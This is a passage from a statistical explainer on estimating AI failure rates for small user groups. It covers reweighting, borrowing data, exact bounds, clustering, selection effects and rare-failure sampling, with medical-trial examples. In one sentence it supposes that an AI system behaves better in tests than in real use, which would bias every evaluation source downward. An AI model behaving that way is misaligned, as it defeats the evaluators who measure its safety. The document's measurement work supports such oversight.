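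*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) proves that if the biases and variances are known, some mixture of the biased and unbiased estimates is always more accurate than the unbiased estimate alone, however large the bias. If the weighted estimate were unavailable, the best mixture would give 7% of the weight to the pooled estimate, even though it is 8.2 points too high for the group at 3.3%, and the rest to the split estimate. This would reduce the error from the split estimate's 2.31 points to 2.22. But the evaluator needs to know *d* to work out these weights, and an evaluator who knew *d* could add it to the weighted estimate instead.

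### Reweighting a cancer trial

The closest published comparison of these estimates concerns treatment effects (differences between two arms of a trial) rather than failure rates. In *Improving Subgroup Analysis Using Methods to Extend Inferences to Specific Target Populations*, Webster-Clark, Matthews and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the PRIME trial, which tested adding the drug panitumumab to chemotherapy for colorectal cancer that had spread. They measured how much the drug changed the share of patients who were alive after a year and whose cancer had not worsened.

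For each subgroup, they gave its members a weight of 1, reweighted the other patients to resemble those members in features such as age, tumour site and general health, and analysed both sets together. All figures in the table are in percentage points. Positive estimates mean that the drug helped, and the width of each 95% interval is in brackets.

| Subgroup | Its own patients only | Other patients, reweighted | Both together |
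|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients (42) | −17 (54) | −0.5 (20) | −9.1 (28) |
| Women (327) | −1.5 (21) | 3.0 (17) | 0.7 (14) |
| Patients with unmutated KRAS (513) | 6.2 (18) | −4.5 (20) | 0.9 (13) |

For the 42 Hispanic patients, borrowing data from 795 non-Hispanic White patients cut the interval width from 54 points to 28. The estimate for women improved less because the data already included 327 women. Weighting also changed little because the men's features were similar to the women's.

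In the third subgroup, patients whose tumours had an unmutated KRAS gene, borrowing gave a misleading answer. The drug helps these patients but not those with a KRAS mutation, and weighting on age or tumour site cannot remove that difference. Borrowing from patients with the mutation cut the estimated benefit from 6.2 points to 0.9 and narrowed the interval, although the original trial had found that the drug delayed progression in patients with unmutated KRAS. Webster-Clark and colleagues included this case to show what happens when the assumptions fail.

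The break-even condition gives very different limits in the three cases. Using standard errors calculated from the interval widths, the reweighted White patients alone would give a more accurate estimate than the Hispanic patients alone as long as the true residual difference was below about 13 points. For women the limit is about 3 points. For patients with unmutated KRAS, the reweighted estimate would be less accurate even with no residual difference, because it is noisier than the group's own estimate.

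The estimate for Hispanic patients also depended heavily on how much weight the White patients received. In the main analysis, the 795 White patients were weighted down to the equivalent of about 50, so Hispanic patients still supplied nearly half of the total weight. When Webster-Clark and colleagues scaled the White patients back up to their original number, the estimate moved from −9.1 points to −1.5. Leaving one feature, KRAS, out of the weights moved the reweighted White patients' estimate from −0.5 to 1.3 and made its interval slightly narrower, so a reader could not have detected the omission from the output.

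The narrower intervals mean the estimates are more precise, but we can't tell whether they are closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true effect for Hispanic patients or women in this trial. The researchers recommend reporting both the separate and combined estimates, and choosing the subgroups and features in advance.

### Why a small group can't reveal its own difference

The obvious estimate of *d* is the split estimate minus the weighted one, but its variance is $V_s + V_w$, which is larger than the variance of the split estimate. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, conclude that measuring the bias is at least as hard as measuring the quantity of interest. If 60 interactions are too few to estimate the failure rate, they are also too few to estimate how far it differs from the pool's.

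For the group with a true rate of 3.3%, *d* is 1 point, but the estimate of *d* has a standard error of 2.3 points. About 41% of the time, the anchor sample contains no failures or only one. The split estimate is then 0% or 1.7%, so the group appears to fail less often than the pool when it actually fails more often. The best weight depends on *d* squared, and noise inflates the squared estimate, which averages 6.4 in this example when the true value is 1.

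No way of combining the two estimates can remove this problem. Oberst and colleagues cite a classic result for estimating a single quantity from measurements with normally distributed noise, which is that no method has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased average at every true value. Any combination that helps when the bias is small must therefore do worse at some larger bias. The James–Stein guarantee doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the total error over several groups.

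### Testing for a difference before pooling

Evaluators often test whether the group differs and borrow other people's data only if the test finds no significant difference. Suppose the evaluator keeps the weighted estimate if the anchor sample has fewer than four failures, the same cut-off as before.

If the true rate is 3.3%, this rule switches to the split estimate 14% of the time. It switches only after at least four failures in the 60-case anchor sample, or 6.7%, so the split estimate is then at least double the true rate. Even when the group doesn't differ at all, testing raises the root mean squared error from 0.33 to 1.15 percentage points. For a group with a true rate of 8%, the test misses the difference 28% of the time, and the evaluator then reports about 2.3%.

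In medicine, researchers use this method to decide whether to add patients from outside a trial. *Externally Controlled Trials* warns that a small trial may miss a real difference. It also objects that the choice is all or nothing, since researchers discard the outside data after a significant result even if the difference is modest.

Zhang, Ham and Jasin model companies that use many past experiments to estimate the effect of a new one. They prove that, in their model, testing first always has a higher mean squared error than the better of two policies, always borrowing or never borrowing. In one of their settings, the past experiments have an average bias of 0.15 and the new experiment has a standard error of 0.8. Always borrowing gives a typical error of 0.15 and never borrowing gives 0.8, while their formula for testing first gives about 0.55.

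The test protects against large biases. When the average bias is 5, the test almost always detects it, and the error stays near 0.8. It protects less well against intermediate biases, which are large enough to spoil the estimate but too small to detect reliably.

Testing also complicates the confidence interval. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (Gao and Yang, 2023) studies the survey version of the problem, in which a researcher has a random sample and a non-random one. It shows that an estimate chosen by a test doesn't follow the usual bell curve, so an interval that ignores the test can be wrong.

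### Estimators that learn how much to borrow

Adaptive estimators replace the yes-or-no decision with a weight that depends on the data. Oberst and colleagues use the simplest version as a reference. It puts the observed gap between the two estimates into the formula for the best weight:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{(\hat{r}_{\text{split}} - \hat{r}_{\text{weighted}})^2 + V_w}{(\hat{r}_{\text{split}} - \hat{r}_{\text{weighted}})^2 + V_w + V_s}$$

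A large gap moves the answer towards the split estimate, and a small gap moves it towards the weighted one. The next table shows results for this method in the running example with 60 interactions, using the weighted estimate's average of 2.3% to calculate $V_s$. It also shows results for a fixed weight of 21% on the split estimate, the weight partial pooling gave when other groups' rates varied by about 1 point. The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

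| Method | True rate 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 0.33 | 1.05 | 2.82 | 5.71 |
| Split estimate | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.84 | 3.50 |
| Test first, then choose | 1.15 | 1.89 | 3.10 | 4.04 |
| Adaptive weight | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| Fixed weight of 21% on the split estimate | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.31 | 4.57 |
| Best possible weight, if *d* were known | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

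The adaptive weight is a fairly safe choice. It is slightly more accurate than both the pooled and split estimates when the true rate is 5.1%, and only slightly less accurate than the split estimate at 8%. But it loses most of the advantage of weighting when the group hardly differs, because a gap often appears by chance in a sample of 60 interactions. The fixed weight does better at every true rate in the table except 8%. Knowing how much groups usually differ helps more here than estimating this group's difference from 60 interactions.

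Oberst and colleagues prove that, if the variances are known and the two estimates are independent, the adaptive weight's mean squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias. Its typical error is therefore at most 1.5 times as large. They also compared the adaptive weight with four published methods, including one that tests first, in 600 combinations of sample size, variance and correlation. In every combination, it stayed more accurate than the unbiased estimate up to a larger bias than the other methods did. When the two estimates were equally precise, that limit was about two standard errors. They advise running a simulation that resembles the real problem before borrowing any data.

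With several sources, an analyst can estimate each one's bias separately or use one average bias for all of them. Zhang, Ham and Jasin compared these options in simulations with up to 80 past experiments. Separate estimates worked best when the biases were small and similar. When the biases averaged close to zero but varied widely, the single average was better. Separate estimates allow positive and negative biases to cancel, but the cancellation is measured against a noisy estimate of the target, so the method partly fits the noise. When the average bias was large, both methods did much worse than not borrowing from the past experiments.

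The case with a large average bias may be the realistic one for an AI evaluator. If every source is a test and the system behaves better in tests than in use, all the sources will underestimate the failure rate, and averaging them won't cancel the error. The two methods also need a separate part of the target data to set the weights. In the simulations, this took 80 of 100 observations, leaving only 20 for the final estimate. An anchor sample of 60 with two failures is too small to divide this way.

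Other adaptive methods can learn a more detailed pattern. *Improving the Efficiency of Subgroup Analysis in Randomized Controlled Trials with TMLE* (Qiu, Nance and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The first estimates a drug's effect from everyone in a trial, averaged over the subgroup's mix of features, then models how the subgroup differs from other patients with the same features and subtracts that difference. The second fits a model of outcomes to all the patients and corrects it with the subgroup's own results.

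They simulated trials of 2,000 patients, about 200 of them in the subgroup, and repeated each simulation 500 times. These are the root mean squared errors in percentage points, as ranges across three ways of generating the data. The estimates in the first column also use patients' features to improve precision.

| How the drug works in the subgroup | Subgroup's patients only | Outcome model from everyone | Adaptive estimate |
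|---|---|---|---|
| Much better than in others | 4.0–4.1 | 3.4–3.6 | 3.5–3.8 |
| About the same | 4.4–4.9 | 3.9–4.2 | 3.2–3.3 |

The adaptive estimate was more accurate than an estimate from the subgroup's own data in all six cases, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% to 97% of the time. The gain was far larger when the subgroup didn't really differ, but the adaptive estimate still helped when the difference was large because that difference was simple enough to model. Qiu and colleagues argue that first testing whether to borrow data would have gained little when the difference was large, since the test would usually have rejected borrowing, but they didn't include a test-first method in the comparison.

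They also applied the adaptive method to LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide with 9,340 patients. For Asian patients, the estimated effect from their data alone was close to zero, with a wide interval. The adaptive estimate was a reduction of about 1.5 percentage points in heart attacks and similar events, with an interval that excluded zero. This could be a real effect that the small subgroup was too noisy to show, or it could come mostly from the other patients, and there isn't enough data to tell which. Two of the researchers work for Novo Nordisk, which sponsored the trial.

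If the features almost identify the user group, the method gives less weight to contexts where the group and other people barely overlap, and it may leave a difference there uncorrected. Failure data is also harder to model than the data from these trials. The simulated subgroups had about 200 patients and an event rate of around 14%, or some 20 to 30 events, while the anchor sample in the running example has one or two.

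Two other methods select individual records. *Adaptive Influence-Based Borrowing Framework for Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in RCTs* (2026) ranks outside patients by how well they match the trial, and borrows the number of top-ranked patients that gives the lowest estimated mean squared error. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls* (2026) also chooses the set with the lowest estimated error, and proves that the estimate of that error becomes accurate as the samples grow. Selecting records this way suits a pool in which some sources resemble real use and others don't. But when the anchor sample is small, the estimated error is very noisy.

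A Bayesian version assigns probabilities to the outside data being relevant or irrelevant, and updates them as results come in. In simulations in *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026), this raised the chance of detecting a real effect in one subgroup from 80% to 89% when the outside patients matched the trial's. When they didn't match, the method sometimes used their data anyway, but this did little harm.

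Sometimes the outside data consists only of published averages for broad groups. A developer might report failure rates by age and by language, while the evaluator wants the rate for older Hindi speakers. Yang, Dempsey and Mukherjee (2026) adapt the James–Stein estimator to this problem in *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects*. They estimate a weight-loss drug's effect by race and sex together, combining data from a trial of that drug with results from trials of a related drug that reported race and sex separately. Under mild conditions, their method has a lower total error across the subgroups than using the first trial's data alone, even if the outside results don't match. As with James–Stein, this doesn't guarantee an improvement for every subgroup.

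All of this assumes that the outside records are usable. D'Alessandro, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Modern causal inference approaches to improve power for subgroup analysis*, warn that borrowing outside records relies on an assumption nobody can fully test, and that a few very large weights can cancel the gain in precision. As an alternative, they suggest using background information to reduce the noise in the group's own data. An AI evaluator could do this by correcting the anchor sample for its mix of prompts, much as Kawano and colleagues corrected for question difficulty.

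### Which conditions favour which estimate

| Condition | Favoured estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The pool already resembles the group's use and is small | Pooled | The sample of all users' conversations, below about 610 records |
| The pool has the wrong mix, and the residual difference is small compared with the split estimate's standard error | Weighted | 60 interactions and a true rate between 1% and 5.1% |
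| The anchor sample is large and the group probably differs | Split | More than 290 interactions and a true rate of 3.3% |
| The trait that defines the group also drives the outcome | Split | Patients with unmutated KRAS |
| The anchor sample is small, but other groups show how large differences usually are | Fixed mixture of split and weighted | 60 interactions, with 21% of the weight on the split estimate |
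| The group has enough failures to model, and its difference follows a simple pattern | Adaptive | The simulated trials with about 200 patients in the subgroup |
| The anchor sample is small, and the residual difference could be very large | Split, with a wide interval | 60 interactions and a true rate that could be 8% |

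## How uncertain are subgroup estimates when failures are rare?

An anchor sample of 60 interactions with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9% for this group, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A confidence interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. For a 95% interval, this should be 95%. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates follow a bell curve. That assumption fails when samples contain only one or two failures, and the standard error itself depends on how many failures the sample happens to contain. In the running example, where the true rate is 2.3%, the usual interval from 60 interactions has only 75% coverage, mainly because a quarter of such samples contain no failures.

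### Exact bounds

If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent interactions all succeed is $(1-r)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 4.9\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of interactions gives nearly the same answer, here 5%. This is a one-sided bound, which suits a question about how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises its upper limit to 6.0%.

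Clopper and Pearson's exact interval extends this to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing this few failures or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing this many or more is 2.5%. The table compares it with the usual interval, Wilson's approximate interval, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

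| Failures in 60 | Usual interval | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0.04% to 5.9% |
| 1 | −1.6% to 4.9% | 0.04% to 8.9% | 0.3% to 8.9% | 0.4% to 8.8% |
| 2 | −1.2% to 7.9% | 0.4% to 11.5% | 0.9% to 11.4% | 1.0% to 11.3% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated AI evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This result understates the problem for rare failures because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a failure rate of 2.3%, intervals from 100 records contain the true rate only about 90% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, since the exact interval is wider than necessary.

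The Bayesian interval excludes very low failure rates. With 60 interactions, its lower limit is 0.04% even if there are no failures, so it can never contain a rate as low as the 0.0037% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4's self-harm failures. A one-sided upper bound avoids this problem.

### When a few records carry most of the weight

Weighted estimates can depend mostly on a few failures even when the data set contains many. Suppose the evaluator has only the red-team set, which has 1,000 records and about 196 failures. Its 100 ordinary prompts each have a weight of 8, so each failure among them adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. A failure on a sensitive prompt adds 0.06 points, and one on an adversarial prompt adds 0.003.

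On average, the sensitive and adversarial failures together contribute 1.5 percentage points. The estimate is therefore about 1.5%, 2.3% or 3.1%, depending on whether zero, one or two of the ordinary prompts fail. The next table shows a 95% interval for each case, with sensitive and adversarial failures held at their average counts.

| Ordinary failures | Chance | Estimate | Usual interval | Effective sample size, from failures | Effective sample size, from weights | Gamma interval |
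|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.5% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 1.1% to 2.0% | 0.2% to 4.9% | 1.1% to 4.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 2.3% | 0.7% to 3.9% | 1.0% to 4.6% | 0.6% to 6.1% | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| 2 | 18% | 3.1% | 0.8% to 5.4% | 1.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 7.1% |

When no ordinary prompt fails, the usual interval is at its narrowest and excludes the true rate of 2.3%. Over repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate about 68% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing records and measures how much the estimate varies, has the same problem, because if no ordinary prompt failed in the records, none will fail in the new samples.

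Whether an effective sample size improves the interval depends on how the evaluator calculates it. One version, common in surveys, divides $\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})$ by the estimated variance. In the first row, this gives an effective sample size of 2,638 from only 1,000 records, because the estimated variance leaves out failures that didn't appear in the sample. The version based only on the weights always gives 154 here. Its interval covers the true rate in all three rows, but it is wider than necessary when failures are concentrated in low-weight contexts and can be too narrow when they are concentrated in high-weight ones.

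Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, use a more cautious method for estimating how common a disease is. Write $a_i$ for the amount that a failure on record *i* would add to the estimate, and let

$$y = \sum_i a_i y_i, \qquad v = \sum_i a_i^2 y_i$$

The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive values) with mean *y* and variance *v*. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean $y + a_{\max}$ and variance $v + a_{\max}^2$. In effect, the upper limit allows for one more failure on the most heavily weighted record.

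In simulated surveys with disease rates of 0.5% and 5%, intervals based on effective sample size sometimes contained the true rate less than 60% of the time. This happened when the disease was very rare and concentrated among the most heavily weighted people, and the weights varied enormously. The gamma interval contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in every setting, but it was often two or three times as wide when the weights varied a lot.

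That caution matters most for subgroups. Bayer and colleagues reanalysed a survey of undiagnosed COVID-19 infections in the United States. For all 8,058 participants, two methods gave similar upper limits for the infection rate, 6.7% and 7.5%. The estimated rate among the 1,281 Hispanic participants was 6.1%, with an upper limit of 11.8% using an effective sample size and 20.0% using the gamma method.

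A Bayesian model can estimate the failure rate in each context and average the results over the target mix. If all 100 ordinary prompts succeed, a model that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an overall estimate of 2.3%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 4.5%. This works well with three contexts but poorly with many. If the evaluator split the ordinary prompts into 50 topics with two records each, the model would estimate a 25% failure rate for every topic, and the overall estimate would rise to about 22%. A hierarchical model avoids this but needs enough failures to estimate how much topics differ.

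With both sources weighted together, an ordinary failure adds only 0.1 points and the pool contains about eight such failures, so the choice of interval matters much less.

### Uncertainty in the weights and labels

These intervals treat the weights as known. If the evaluator estimates the target mix from *m* unlabelled interactions, the mix adds a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x p_g(x) f(x)^2 - r_g^2}{m}}$$

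With 500 unlabelled interactions, this error is 0.19 points, which raises the full pool's total error from 0.33 to 0.38. With 100, it is 0.42, which is larger than the pool's error, and collecting more labels would not reduce it. The evaluator can account for this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples both the pool and the unlabelled interactions and refits the weights each time. The bootstrap won't detect a residual group difference or a classifier that always labels adversarial prompts as ordinary.

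The judge's errors can matter more. Calibrating the judge on 200 good replies, as before, adds a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. In the disease simulations, intervals that ignored false positives had almost zero coverage, while those that combined all the sources of error mostly had coverage above 95%.

### Repeated prompts and shared testers

The exact bound assumes that every interaction is independent. If 12 people supplied five interactions each, someone whose first request fails may be more likely to have another failure. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between outcomes from the same person and *k* the number of interactions per person. The sample is then worth about

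$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent interactions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 interactions are worth 20, and no failures would allow a rate of up to 13.9%. If everyone's interactions either all succeeded or all failed, there would be only 12 independent results and the bound would be 22%. A sample with no failures can't reveal the correlation, so the evaluator has to assume a value or take one from similar data.

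*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated quantities from broadcast frames by combining human labels with a model's predictions. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that accounted for which frames came from the same broadcast contained it 93% to 95% of the time, except in one setting with few labelled broadcasts, where the figure was 88%.

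The standard correction adds the products of errors within each cluster to the variance. With no failures, it adds nothing because every error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction also understates uncertainty in small evaluations. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size they tested.

Running the same prompt repeatedly also creates clusters. Running the 100 ordinary red-team prompts ten times each would improve the estimate for those prompts but still provide little evidence about other ordinary prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) accounts for this clustering in coding benchmarks with a two-level bootstrap, which resamples the problems and then the runs of each problem. For red-team data, resampling testers, with each tester's data kept together, serves the same purpose.

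### Right on average or right for each group

Partial pooling gives narrower intervals, but their coverage is usually right only on average over groups. If groups' true rates again vary by about 1 point around 2.3%, a partially pooled 95% interval from 60 interactions is about 3.5 points wide, compared with nearly 9 points for the exact interval after one failure. The partially pooled interval nearly always contains the true rate for groups whose rate is 2.3% or 3.3%, but only about half the time at 4.3% and almost never at 8%. Average coverage over all groups is still about 97%.

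Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, warns that coverage for an outlying group can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that outlying groups are often the ones people worry about most. An average coverage guarantee is enough for a developer who wants most of 50 published intervals to contain the true failure rate, but not for a regulator asking whether the system is safe for one group, especially if that group is under investigation because it seems unusual.

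Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that even the average coverage of standard shrunken 95% intervals can fall to 74% if the true values don't follow a bell curve. Their alternative intervals have the same centres but are wider, to allow for the bias from shrinkage, and they guarantee 95% average coverage without assuming a bell curve. In a study of how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, these intervals were still 12% to 25% as wide as the unshrunk ones. Similar intervals in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) were 15% to 50% narrower than standard ones. With both methods, coverage for a particular subgroup can still be too low.

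A confidence interval can draw on data from other groups and still keep the right coverage for each group. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) does this by testing every possible value for a group and keeping those the group's data don't rule out. The other groups' data determine how each test splits its 5% chance of error between high and low results, but the total stays at 5%. The interval is therefore shorter when the group's result is close to what the other groups' data predict, and can be longer when it isn't.

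Hoff applied this method to household radon levels in 82 Minnesota counties. The new intervals were narrower than the standard intervals in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average. The guarantee assumes bell-shaped data within each county, so it doesn't apply directly to a group with one or two failures.

### Looking for the worst of many groups

Evaluators often look through many groups and report the one with the highest failure rate. The more groups they check, the higher the highest estimate tends to be by chance. If 20 groups all have a true rate of 2.3% and 60 interactions each, the highest split estimate is at least 5% in 97% of cases.

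Requiring more failures before flagging a group reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems:

| Failures needed to flag a group | Chance of flagging at least one of 20 groups at 2.3% | Chance of flagging a group at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 72% |
| 5 | 22% | 53% |
| 6 | 5% | 35% |

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest general one, divides the allowed error by the number of groups. To show that one group's rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 interactions without a failure. To show it for 20 groups at once, the evaluator needs 117 from each group.

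Neufeld, Perry and Witten review the underlying problem in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026). In one simulation, they picked the highest of several estimates and calculated the usual 90% interval for it. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when the candidates differed little, and 89% of the time when one clearly stood out. The problem is therefore worst when the candidates are hard to distinguish.

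In another simulation, one candidate had the highest true value. Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate ranked highest by chance. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer methods whose coverage holds whichever candidate is selected. One such method splits the data, using one part to choose a group and the other to estimate its rate. With 60 interactions per group and a rate of 2.3%, each half of a group's data would contain fewer than one failure on average, so a fresh sample from the chosen group would be more useful.

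The problem is harder to spot when a computer searches for the subgroup. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) warns about searches for patients whom a treatment harms, because the search picks a subgroup for its extreme result. If a search picks out young Hindi speakers asking about medication, for example, the audit should count every subgroup the search could have returned, even if the report mentions only one.

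Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat certifying a group as safe and flagging it as badly served as separate tasks. For certification, their bounds hold for all groups at once. Mistaken flags do less damage, so for flagging they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are mistaken. They audited COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, across 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

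Their method uses the bootstrap, which becomes unstable for small groups. The first version gave bounds too wide to be useful except for the largest groups. The improved version sets a minimum group size below which it stops relying on the group's own variance, so small groups still get wide bounds. The method's guarantees hold only in large samples, so exact bounds are safer for a group with one or two failures.

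Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, estimate that a European audit could involve 2,592 groups, formed by combining attributes such as ethnicity, nationality and gender. At 60 interactions per group, the audit would need more than 155,000 labels. They propose testing each group against a fixed standard. An "optimist" accepts the system unless the data show it falls short for some group, while a "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show it is good enough for every group.

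The pessimist's version seems better for safety, because a lack of data then counts against the system. But the proposed formula uses the usual standard error, which is zero when a group has no failures, so a group with a single successful interaction would pass. An exact bound fixes this. The formula also doesn't correct for testing many groups.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Some failures are too rare to count by running the model normally. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about a million replies to see ten harmful ones. Two studies from October 2026 reduce the number of replies needed by making failures more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

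*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates many replies to one prompt in parallel. At regular intervals, the method pauses to sort the unfinished replies into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful, then gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look risky. The method might copy these until there are 500, each with a fiftieth of its earlier weight, and reduce the other 990 to 500, each with more weight than before. The risky replies still carry 1% of the total weight, so the final weighted share of harmful replies is unbiased even if the sorting is poor.

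In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text from a harmless opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best versions of the alternative sampling method used 14,336 samples per run, and their estimates, averaged over 40 runs, were within about 4% of that rate. But estimates from single runs typically varied by more than the rate itself, and the reference rate came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so the close agreement was partly luck. The best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

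They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. For illegal goods, the average estimate was 0.31% against a reference of 0.25%, and estimates varied less between runs than they would with ordinary samples of that size. For disinformation and hate, where the rates were about 3% and 4%, estimates varied at least as much as they would with ordinary samples, so there was no gain in precision.

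An evaluator can reuse the same samples under a broader definition of harm, which would help when one group has stricter rules than another. At lower toxicity thresholds, estimates from the main versions of the method stayed within 3% of the reference. Two other methods, which steer the model towards the original kind of failure, gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare the next-token probabilities of a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made to these probabilities, then push further in the same direction until failures are common enough to count. They use an unlabelled scan to choose how far to push, then label 1,024 replies at that setting to estimate its failure rate. From the token probabilities of the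 failed replies, they estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with the setting. They then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model's failure rate along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two passwords without leaking information through its timing. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away from that setting, so if each step divided the failure rate by five, its rate would be about 0.0017%. Measuring a rate that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies.

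Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low. The researchers also tried importance weights, weighting each failed reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This worked well when failures took a single form. In one harder task, the altered model never produced the kinds of failure that the original did, and the weighted estimate was 77 times too low. Its bootstrap interval was also far from the true value, because resampling can't add kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. The red-team interval is too narrow for the same reason when no ordinary prompt fails.

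Both methods estimate how often the model fails on a fixed prompt. Reweighting accounts for how often the target group sends each kind of prompt, so neither can replace the other. Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 tries on most of a group's prompts, but one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind on which it fails 10% of the time. That kind causes about ten times as many failures as all the others together, so even perfect estimates for the common prompts would miss most of the failures.

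An evaluator could combine the two by taking a random sample of the group's prompts and estimating each prompt's failure rate precisely. If prompt type alone determined the failure rate, as in the running example, knowing the exact rate for each of the 60 anchor prompts would cut the standard error from 1.9 points to 0.55. If each prompt always failed or always succeeded, the standard error would stay at 1.9 points.

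## Which further data would improve a subgroup estimate most?

If the target group fails as often as other users in the same context, the evaluator in the running example gains most from measuring the target mix better or labelling more ordinary prompts. If its failure rate differs, neither helps much, and the evaluator needs more labelled interactions from the group itself.

### Where to put new labels

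Suppose the evaluator can label *n* new test prompts and choose how many come from each context. With $n_x$ labels in context *x*, the weighted estimate has variance

$$\sum_x \frac{p_g(x)^2 \sigma_x^2}{n_x}, \qquad \sigma_x = \sqrt{f(x)\,(1-f(x))}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of failure in that context. One more label in context *x* lowers the variance by about $p_g(x)^2\sigma_x^2/n_x^2$. If that gain were larger in one context than in another, moving a label there would help, so at the best allocation the gain is equal everywhere. This gives

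$$n_x = n\,\frac{p_g(x)\,\sigma_x}{\sum_{x'} p_g(x')\,\sigma_{x'}}$$

and a variance of $\left(\sum_x p_g(x)\sigma_x\right)^2/n$. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's paper of 1934.

| Prompt type | Share of the group's use | Standard deviation of failure | Product | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.099 | 0.080 | 62% |
| Sensitive | 18% | 0.218 | 0.039 | 31% |
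| Adversarial | 2% | 0.458 | 0.009 | 7% |

With 1,000 labels, this allocation gives a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. The red-team mix gives 0.83 and would need about 4,200 labels to reach 0.40. Labelling in proportion to the target mix gives 0.45, so most of the benefit comes from getting the mix roughly right.

For an evaluator who already has the 2,000 pool records, the best use of 1,000 more labels is about 775 ordinary prompts and 225 sensitive ones, which lowers the standard error from 0.33 to 0.25. Another red-team set of the same size would lower it only to 0.30. The best split differs from the percentages above because the pool already has more adversarial prompts than the estimate requires.

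Labels can also differ in price. The standard adjustment, given in Hait's (2026) *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, divides the number of labels for each context by the square root of its cost per label. If sensitive prompts need a clinician who costs four times as much, the evaluator should halve the ratio of sensitive prompts to other prompts in the labeled set.

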